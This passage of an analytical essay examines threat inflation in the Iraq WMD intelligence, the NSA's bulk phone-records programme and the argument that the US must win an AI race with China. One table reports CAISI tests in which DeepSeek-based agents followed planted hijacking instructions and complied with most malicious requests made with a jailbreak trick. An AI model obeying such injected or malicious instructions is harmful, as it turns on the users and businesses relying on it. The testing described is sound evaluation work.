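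| Chilcot, 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including Blair's notes to Bush | The JIC did not question its assumptions enough | Blair presented the threat with unjustified certainty |

Bush set up the WMD Commission himself, hoping to head off a congressional panel, according to Colby and Baker (2014). Some commentators later claimed that the commission had cleared him of lying. Media Matters (2006), a liberal media watchdog, replied by quoting the commission's statement that it was "not authorized" to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

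The Senate committee's second report, published four years after the first, concluded that officials' statements had some basis in CIA reporting but went beyond it, according to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. The committee's Republican minority attacked this conclusion, and the administration's defenders argued that the real cause was bad intelligence. The committee's conclusion and the defenders' argument are compatible, because the agencies gave Bush and Cheney a false picture but recorded some doubts, which the two men then left out.

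Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reached a similar conclusion about Blair, who had written in his foreword to the dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt and that the JIC should have told Blair so, but he found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. None of the five inquiries found that Bush or Blair knew Iraq had no such weapons. The findings therefore support a charge of exaggeration, and in the American case also of suppression, but not the charge that the leaders invented the threat.

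### Whether officials pressed the analysts

Neither the Senate committee nor the WMD Commission found that political pressure had changed a judgment about Iraq's weapons. The committee's staff interviewed more than 160 people, and no analyst reported pressure to alter an assessment of those weapons. Analysts who had briefed Cheney on his visits to the CIA said he had asked probing questions without pushing for a particular answer. The committee's chairman asked many analysts about pressure at a hearing that senior officials also attended, a poor setting for candour. He also offered confidential interviews.

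The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), by contrast, argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the Estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The timing is partial evidence against this. Analysts began raising their estimates of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball, and the argument about the tubes began in 2001. But the timing does not explain why so much doubt disappeared in the autumn of 2002.

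Pressure on analysts was more visible over whether Iraq worked with al-Qaeda. For a paper in June 2002, a senior CIA manager asked analysts how far they could "stretch to the maximum the evidence". The paper openly described its approach as "purposefully aggressive", but the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation still received one complaint. A Pentagon policy office then prepared its own briefing, which suggested that Iraq had helped with the attacks of 11 September 2001. The office included a slide criticising the CIA's methods when it briefed the White House and the defense secretary, but left it out when it briefed the CIA. Even so, the committee heard from no one who had changed an assessment because of pressure.

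The WMD Commission's evidence suggests that much of the pressure came from inside the agencies. Analysts told the commission that managers rewarded conclusions that fitted the consensus. Two analysts who pushed for corrections after the invasion had to leave their unit, and one said his director had accused him of "making waves".

### The 2004 reforms and Directive 203

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created a director of national intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies, a job that had belonged to the CIA's director. It also requires the new director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and "independent of political considerations", according to ODNI's *Objectivity*.

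The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director first issued in 2007. The later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and point out when a judgment has changed. They must also express likelihood in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" or "probable" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%.

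Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst might think something 70% likely but have low confidence because the only source is one doubtful witness. The directive forbids stating both in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them.

The 2002 Estimate's claim about mobile laboratories shows what difference the rules could make. It reads: "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents" (BW means biological warfare). The version below is invented but uses only information the CIA had at the time.

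| Rewritten judgment | Rule it follows |
|---|---|
| Iraq probably has mobile facilities for producing biological agents. | State likelihood on the fixed scale |
| We have low confidence in this judgment. | Keep confidence in a separate sentence |
| It rests mainly on one Iraqi asylum seeker, whom we cannot question ourselves. One foreign service doubts his reliability, and photographs contradict his description of one site. | Describe the quality of sources |
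| We are assuming that Iraq restarted banned work after UN inspectors left in 1998. If it did not, his account is much less believable. | State assumptions and what follows if they are wrong |
| He may have invented the facilities, and Iraq may have stopped making biological agents. | Consider alternatives |
| In December 2000 we could not confirm that Iraq had produced such agents. Since then we have received only two further reports that we have not discredited. | Explain changes in judgment |
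| Records of his work and travel could change this assessment. | Identify evidence that would alter the judgment |

The first sentence is still wrong. No rule could have determined whether the analysts should write "probably" or "roughly even chance". But a senator who read the rest would have known to ask about the asylum seeker. The rewriting also depends on the CIA sharing its doubts with the analysts who wrote the Estimate, which it did not do in 2002. Confidence levels alone would not have been enough, because the 2002 Estimate already had them. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows that the Estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

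### How the rules have worked under political pressure

The directive gives analysts an ombudsman, who can investigate complaints of politicisation in confidence and recommend changes. Analysts must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombudsman reports to one of the director's deputies and has no power under the directive to correct an assessment or stop its release. The rules do not apply to politicians' speeches, so they would not have stopped Cheney from saying "no doubt".

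It is also unclear how well the standards measure good analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that they rest on the assumptions that reviewers can apply them consistently, that they capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. The paper's experiments found practical limits on how consistently reviewers can apply them.

Barry Zulauf, who became ombudsman in 2018, writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the agencies are not immune to outside influence or to internal disputes over policy. In January 2021, after the 2020 election, he reported to Congress that politicisation had affected work on foreign interference in it. Managers had held back some analysis of Russia because political appointees disliked it, and some China analysts had been reluctant to support policies they opposed.

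The National Intelligence Council's assessment of Venezuela in April 2025, which preceded Tulsi Gabbard's firing of the council's heads, was a harder test. The council's analysts concluded that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang Tren de Aragua, and they recorded a partial dissent by the FBI, expressing uncertainty and disagreement as the directive intended. According to emails reported by the New York Times, an aide to Gabbard had asked for the document to be rewritten so that it could not be "used against" her or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion.

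That June the Defense Intelligence Agency preliminarily estimated that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Its analysts marked the finding as low confidence, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cited that label when he dismissed it. He removed the agency's director in August. Critics inferred that the estimate was the reason, but the Pentagon said only that Hegseth had lost confidence in him. Directive 203 requires analysts to admit what they do not know, but it does not stop a political superior from citing that admission to dismiss their findings or from firing the people in charge.

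## The collection of Americans' phone records after 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect records of Americans' telephone calls. The agency collected them in bulk until 2015. The threat used to justify this power was real, unlike Iraq's weapons, since al-Qaeda had just killed almost 3,000 people and wanted to kill more. But it was unclear whether the phone records helped to stop further attacks, and the public could not ask until an NSA contractor leaked a court order in 2013.

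### The "scary memos"

The collection of phone records was part of a larger programme, which also intercepted some international calls and emails without a warrant. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, each time with a new threat assessment. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how officials wrote these assessments. CIA analysts drafted the main text, at first without knowing its purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph, which a senior White House official had originally given him. It said that the terrorists had the ability and intention to attack inside the United States, and it recommended that the president authorise the surveillance. If CIA lawyers thought a draft did not make a compelling case, they asked the analysts for more threat information or revisions.

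From 2005 the new office of the director of national intelligence prepared the assessments, which staff called the "scary memos". The staff understood that the programme would probably continue if they identified a threat. The White House supplied a recommendation, which suggests that the justification came after the decision. But the office's inspector general found the later drafting process reasonable, and analysts said the evidence of a threat was overwhelming.

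A more serious problem was that Justice Department lawyers used the assessments to decide whether there was still a threat of attack. There clearly was, but that did not establish that the phone records were useful against it.

### How analysts searched the records

The fullest public account of the phone records collection is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan watchdog within the executive branch. Every day, certain telephone companies sent the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls, most of them between people inside the United States. The records included the date, time and length of each call and the numbers involved. They did not include names or what anyone said, though the government could easily find out who owned a number. The NSA kept the records for five years.

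An analyst started from one number, called the seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist group. The analyst could then see every number that had been in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. The total grows quickly:

| Steps from the seed | If everyone has 75 contacts | If everyone has 100 contacts |
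|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,625 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 421,875 | 1,000,000 |

These are upper limits, because people who know each other share contacts. Assuming 75 contacts per number, the board estimated that a year's searches, from about 300 seeds, would take in over 120 million numbers. From 2012 the NSA could copy such results into a separate database, which analysts could search without having to show any suspicion about the number they entered.

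### The secret reading of Section 215

Bush at first relied on his own authority as president. In late 2005 the press revealed the warrantless interceptions, and the telephone companies began to worry about supplying records without a court order. The government's lawyers turned to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. The FBI had to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

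In March 2006, after debating Section 215 of the Patriot Act, Congress added a requirement that records collected under it be "relevant" to an investigation. The government's plan to use the section to collect everyone's phone records was not part of the public debate.

Two months later the lawyers told the court that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others, and that analysts could find them only by searching the whole collection. They argued that all the records were therefore relevant. They attached a declaration about the threat from al-Qaeda and asked the judge to defer to the executive's assessment of that threat. The judge approved the request the next day without a written opinion. No judge publicly explained the reasoning until August 2013.

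The board objected that, under this argument, any collection of records is relevant if searching it might turn something up, so the word "relevant" no longer limits what the government can collect. It added that the law allowed the FBI to obtain records but did not mention the NSA. The board's two dissenting members thought the government's reading was reasonable, as did more than a dozen judges of the secret court.

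The court relied on the government to describe the programme accurately. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had the required approval. Officials had sworn to the court that this was not happening. The department reported the violation itself, and the NSA blamed a misunderstanding of the court's orders. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity" and made the NSA get the court's permission for each search. But he let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly told him that it was vital to national security.

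### What the leak made possible

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the programme from secret briefings but could not correct him in public without revealing classified information. Clapper later apologised for the answer.

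On 5 June *The Guardian* published an order to the telephone company Verizon, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. In February the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different NSA programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had monitored them. The order showed that the NSA was collecting the records of Verizon's customers, so opponents among them could now challenge the collection in court.

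For seven years, no official told the public how the government was interpreting Section 215. Even after June 2013, the board noted, almost everything the government disclosed was about programmes that had already leaked. Leaking is still a crude form of disclosure, since one person decides what to reveal and the country's enemies can read it too.

### How the 54 plots shrank

Officials responded to the leaks by citing how many threats they said the surveillance had stopped. President Barack Obama said that it had averted at least 50, according to ProPublica's *Claim on "Attacks Thwarted" by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that two programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. His committee published a document entitled *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection*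 (Rogers, 2013). Another congressman, James Lankford, said that all 54 plots were in the United States.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, was more careful. In testimony replayed in WNYC Studios' *Not All Plots Not All Thwarted*, he said the programmes had "contributed to understanding, disrupting" 54 events, 13 of them in the United States. When Senator Patrick Leahy questioned him that October, he agreed that not all of the 54 were plots.

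The 54 cases also covered a second programme, in which the NSA reads the emails and listens to the calls of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of another law. The board found that only 12 of the 54 had involved the phone records, so the other 42 could not support collecting them.

| What was counted | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attacks that Rogers said the two programmes had thwarted | 54 |
| Cases that used the phone records | 12 |
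| Cases in which the records arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Cases in which they directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot | 0 |

The most famous case was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA came across the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, while monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records later supplied a new number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. In two other well-known cases, the records only repeated what the FBI had found by other means. These were a plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange and the investigation of David Headley, who had helped organise the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

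The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between his number and one it was tracking in Somalia, and the FBI reopened an old investigation of him. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. None of them was charged with planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that the programme was illegal but upheld the convictions, because the phone records had not tainted the evidence. The court said that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, that impression was inconsistent with the classified file.

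The claim about 54 thwarted attacks was exaggerated. It is less clear that anyone meant to deceive, since people repeating Alexander's "contributed to" could have carelessly changed it to "thwarted".

### The board's test of effectiveness

The board had five members, no more than three of whom could belong to the same party. They read secret court opinions and reports by inspectors general, and the NSA showed them how the system worked. They let the agencies check draft passages for factual errors but did not submit their conclusions for approval. Their report was an independent review because they had no stake in the programme. They could only recommend changes.

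For each of the 12 cases, the board asked what the phone records had contributed and whether the government could have got the same result with a narrower request. The FBI can demand a suspect's records with a subpoena or a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. Getting records this way may take days, and companies had to keep them for only 18 months. The NSA's collection was faster to search, went back five years and immediately showed the contacts of a suspect's contacts. The board found little sign that these advantages had mattered in any of the cases. It could not identify one involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation".

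It found no evidence of bad faith, but a majority of three members recommended ending the programme. A month earlier, a group of experts appointed by Obama had reached a similar conclusion, writing in a passage later quoted by the Cato Institute that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks".

### Insurance and false leads

One of the government's two main replies was that the records helped investigators rule out leads. In five of the 12 cases, the records had indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection, which let agents concentrate on other work. The board accepted that this was useful but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records.

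The other argument for the programme was that it worked like fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, argued that its value might become clear only during another large plot. If the programme had a 10% chance each year of stopping an attack, it would still have about a 48% chance of going seven years without stopping one (0.9⁷). The lack of successes is therefore weak evidence that it would never have one.

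The board's case-by-case comparison is better evidence because it did not depend on waiting for a rare event. Analysts had used the records in real investigations, where narrower requests would nearly always have been enough. The board also pointed out that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, including the subway plot.

Officials also said the records could have exposed one of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. But the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have had American phone companies search for calls to it without collecting anyone else's records.

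Elisebeth Collins Cook, the other dissenter, thought the majority gave too much weight to whether the programme had stopped attacks and too little to how it helped set priorities. She noted that analysts looked at the information of fewer than one in a million people. Yet she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy. She and Brand both wanted to keep it, but joined the majority in recommending that analysts search two steps from a seed instead of three.

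### The 2015 ruling and the replacement programme

In December 2013 one federal judge called the programme probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it eleven days later. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed the second decision in May 2015. It held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, because records were not "relevant" just because they might be useful one day. It did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. The court also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the secret interpretation of the law by renewing it, since few legislators could have known about that interpretation.

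Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the following month. Under the act, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for a particular number or other search term. The agency could then obtain the matching records and, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in a later report, a "second set" based on the first.

This was much narrower, but in 2018 the NSA still received more than 434 million call records from 11 targets, according to the trade publication FCW, though some were duplicates. That June the agency announced that it was deleting the records it had gathered under the act, because companies had sent some that it was not entitled to have. The errors continued, and in early 2019 the agency suspended the programme.

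The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the replacement had cost more than $100 million over three years. It led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI new information, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020). After one, agents vetted a person and took no further action, and after the other, they opened an investigation.

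The Trump administration still asked Congress to make the power permanent. But Congress had given it an expiry date, and it lapsed in March 2020 when legislators failed to agree on a renewal. The expiry date meant that supporters had to win a vote to keep the power, rather than opponents having to win one to end it. Congress could also set expiry dates for powers over AI.

### The board since January 2025

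In January 2025 President Trump fired the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one Republican, and the board could not issue formal reports or open new investigations with only one member. The two fired members with more time left in their terms sued. Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009, ruled for them in May, and the government appealed.

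Their lawyer told an appeals panel in November 2026 that Congress had meant the board to be independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). In 2007 Congress had moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause under which members served at the president's pleasure, but it did not expressly forbid the president to fire them without cause. In the summer of 2026, a Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission also made the case harder to win by widening the president's power to remove officials, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warns that the outcome could affect other agencies.

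In April 2026, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702, the board's staff published a report on it. They found that FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% of searches followed the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) calls the findings a strong case for renewal. The findings may well be right, since the full board had also judged Section 702 valuable in 2014. But the president whose agencies use the power had fired the board members most likely to disagree, and Congress had no written dissents like Brand's and Cook's to compare with the staff's conclusions.

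## The argument that the United States must win an AI race with China

Since 2017, American technology companies and officials have warned that China could overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). The usual argument is that China is racing to build the most powerful AI, that the winner will gain lasting power over everyone else, and that the United States can stay ahead only if its companies move faster. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. People who make the argument have asked for military contracts, subsidies, freedom from regulation and the right to train AI on copyrighted work. They have made most of the argument in public, unlike the case for collecting phone records.

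### How the argument spread

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began citing China when they wanted something from the US government, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the armed forces, cited China in calling for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

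According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official inferred that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

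The belief that the winner takes everything rests on a theory that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI will eventually do AI research itself, so the leading country will improve its AI faster than its rivals and pull further ahead, and could then invent weapons that disarm them with little loss to itself.

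A small lead in AI could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development enough and rivals can't copy or steal the results. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months in two countries, and one is six months ahead. The leader will always be twice as capable as the follower. Now suppose that once AI takes over the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. After 11.25 months, the leader has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable as when it started. The follower, which reaches the same starting point six months later, has not finished its first doubling.

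### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other 14 members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, the head of AI at Google's cloud business and the director of Microsoft's research laboratories. Former officials, scientists and a university president also served.

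In its final report of March 2021, the commission called for more spending on AI across the government. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and about $35 billion for American chip factories, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

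The case for the factories held even without an AI race, because a single plant 110 miles from China made most of the world's most advanced chips and a blockade could have cut off the supply.

Several commissioners worked for companies that could expect to sell more to the government if it followed this advice. Schmidt also invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman, according to a CNBC investigation that Newsio republished. One person it quoted called this "absolutely a conflict", but CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken ethics rules. Congress had also wanted people from the industry on the commission. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners from Google and Microsoft abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

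Schmidt had financial ties to China too. In 2019 his foundation put $17 million into a fund that invested in a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio, according to Quartz. Although he warned about Chinese AI, this gave him a reason to play down the threat, since restrictions on Chinese companies could have reduced the investment's value.

### The lawsuit over the commission's secrecy

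The commission worked in private for its first year, holding dozens of meetings and receiving more than 100 briefings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. When the commission did not provide them, EPIC sued in September 2019 under two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to hand over existing documents on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers as they go.

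In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was an agency and had to release its documents. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because it had to look backward under the public-records law and forward under the open-meetings law. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the act creating the commission expressly exempted other bodies from the open-meetings law but did not mention the commission, so the judge concluded that the law applied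 to it.

The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020 and released thousands of pages, including working-group papers and emails from Schmidt and the heads of Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. Outsiders could now comment before the commission finished its report. EPIC urged the commission to recommend binding limits on the use of AI. The commission did not, but it proposed risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a larger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Under the open-meetings law, the public could see who was giving the advice and how, but could not force the commission to correct it.

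### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations in its annual report to Congress. The top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies.

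The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That statement is about emerging technologies in general and does not show that China had a crash programme to build AGI. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence "threadbare". One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had an interest in the outcome because he also advised Palantir's chief executive, though he was one member of a bipartisan commission.

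### What the companies asked for in March 2025

President Trump's administration asked the public in early 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, by Transformer's count, and brought it into every proposal. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both OpenAI and Google on the competition. The table sets the danger each company described beside what it wanted:

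| Company | Threat stated | Main requests | How the company could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Freedom to train on copyrighted work, relief from state AI laws, faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI | Lower legal costs, more computing power, a large customer |
| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Copyright exceptions for training, one federal approach in place of state laws, more energy, lighter export rules | Lower legal costs, more foreign sales |
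| Anthropic | Adversaries may obtain very powerful AI, partly through smuggled chips | Tighter chip export controls, government security tests of models, 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, more government use of AI | Weaker Chinese competitors, more power, a large customer |

Some of these requests follow from the threat more directly than others. Large models need a lot of electricity, so a country that wants more of them needs more power stations. The copyright request is harder to justify. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could use any data and Americans could not, the race was "effectively over". That is a reason to give American companies access to the data, but Congress could do so and still make them pay the authors. Anthropic's request for government testing is unusual because it could delay the company's own products, although a large company can withstand a delay more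 easily than a small one.

The companies also recommended opposite responses to the same danger, and each response suited the company's own business. Anthropic wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. At least one of them must be wrong about how to respond, even if both are right about the danger from China.

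The administration opened its Action Plan, published in July 2025, by declaring a race for "global dominance". It promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres and discourage state AI laws. The companies got much of what they had asked for, but the administration already favoured deregulation, so this is weak evidence that their requests shaped the plan. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His AI adviser, David Sacks, then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 can hardly have been the reason for the decision, so Sacks was justifying it after the fact.

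### The government's tests of DeepSeek

R1 was a cheap and capable open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and run it. In the Action Plan the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to study Chinese models, including whether they repeated Communist Party positions. In September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks:

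| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cybersecurity tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Malicious instructions planted to hijack an AI agent | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them |
| Openly malicious requests, with a common trick for getting around safeguards | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94%, the American models with 8% |
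| Misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
| Cost of similar performance | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford objected in a blog post that CAISI had found no hidden code and no data leaking to China, and that weak safeguards are not the same as hostile intent. He was right that the tests do not show sabotage, but a business choosing a model for its email system still has good reason to care whether a stranger can hijack the model, whatever DeepSeek intended.

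The results are better evidence for a warning to customers than for the argument that the United States must race China, because if DeepSeek was far behind, as Lutnick said, the United States was in less danger of losing. A large American lead helped Lutnick promote American products, while companies that wanted deregulation benefited from a small one.

Estimates of the gap also depend on the test. Abiri cites a ranking based on which chatbot's answers people preferred, where the gap fell from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025. CAISI found a wider gap later that year on difficult technical work. In April 2026, Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's V4 model about three to six months behind its American equivalent. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese but remain some months behind the best American models.

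### The argument that the race began as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". He disputes the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and turn it into lasting dominance, and says this claim comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". He fears that if American leaders act on it, China will have to start racing too. He does not deny that Chinese companies compete with American ones, and he grants that AI might at some point give the leading country a permanent advantage, so his disagreement is mainly about what China has been doing.

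Yi-Ling Liu, who has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, sets out evidence for this view in an article for Transformer. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need.

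*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why such a story might spread, drawing on the political scientist Jack Snyder, who studied how groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies fit part of this description, since they know more than legislators about what AI can do and they gain from policies that favour rapid development. People can sincerely believe an estimate that also serves their budget, as with the Air Force's forecasts in the missile gap.

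But Snyder's account fits the claim about technology better than the claim about China. OpenAI knows what its own unreleased models can do, but it has no special access to the Chinese government's plans, and scholars of China can check what it says about them. Rendall and colleagues say only that some advocates "may be deliberately inflating" the threat, while others probably believe it.

Rendall and colleagues also describe three dangers of racing: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or both countries might cut safety work and lose control of what they build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use some of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China does not attack first and the American government chooses to use the lead that way, and they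 see little sign that the Trump administration would. Aschenbrenner later started a fund that invests in energy, chip and data-centre companies, so he profits if others act on his forecast.

### Whether deregulation or chip limits would help

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the rivalry is real and asks whether dropping safety rules would help to win it. He says that deregulation makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies significantly, and the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safety lost. He rejects all three assumptions:

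- Chinese developers catch up within months, so the United States would give up its safeguards for a brief advantage.
- Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and investment does not simply flee regulated markets.
- Deregulation makes it easier for enemies and terrorists to obtain tools for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Abiri's point about short leads is the most persuasive, though it also implies that China is a close competitor, as advocates of racing say. His case that rules don't slow companies is weaker, because much of the research behind it is about environmental regulation. Rules requiring cleaner car engines may be a poor guide to how safety tests would affect a company that releases a new AI model every few months. The length of the delay also matters, since a two-week test would use up little of a three-month lead, but a six-month licensing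 process would use up all of it.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that American engineers set safety limits even during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed limiting each person's risk of death from nuclear power to 1 in 10,000 a year. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use the race with China to justify military systems that would fail the standards of that era.

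*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises a different remedy, controlling AI by the amount of computing used to train it. Biden's executive order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and his export rules limited China's access to powerful chips. Computing is easy to count, but some weapons need little of it. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest chips. Chinese developers produced a dataset, Zhousidun, for training a system to find radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. That system would not need a frontier model either.

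Gupta and Reddie also think that computing thresholds favour large companies, which can afford the reporting and secure buildings that regulators require. Rules that apply to everyone do have this effect, but a small laboratory that never comes near 10²⁶ operations would have had nothing to report. Their argument about shifting aims is stronger. The government never defined which military uses it was trying to prevent, so it had no fixed test to meet when its priorities changed. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, though this payment does not seem to reduce any danger the chips posed.

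### The case for taking the threat seriously

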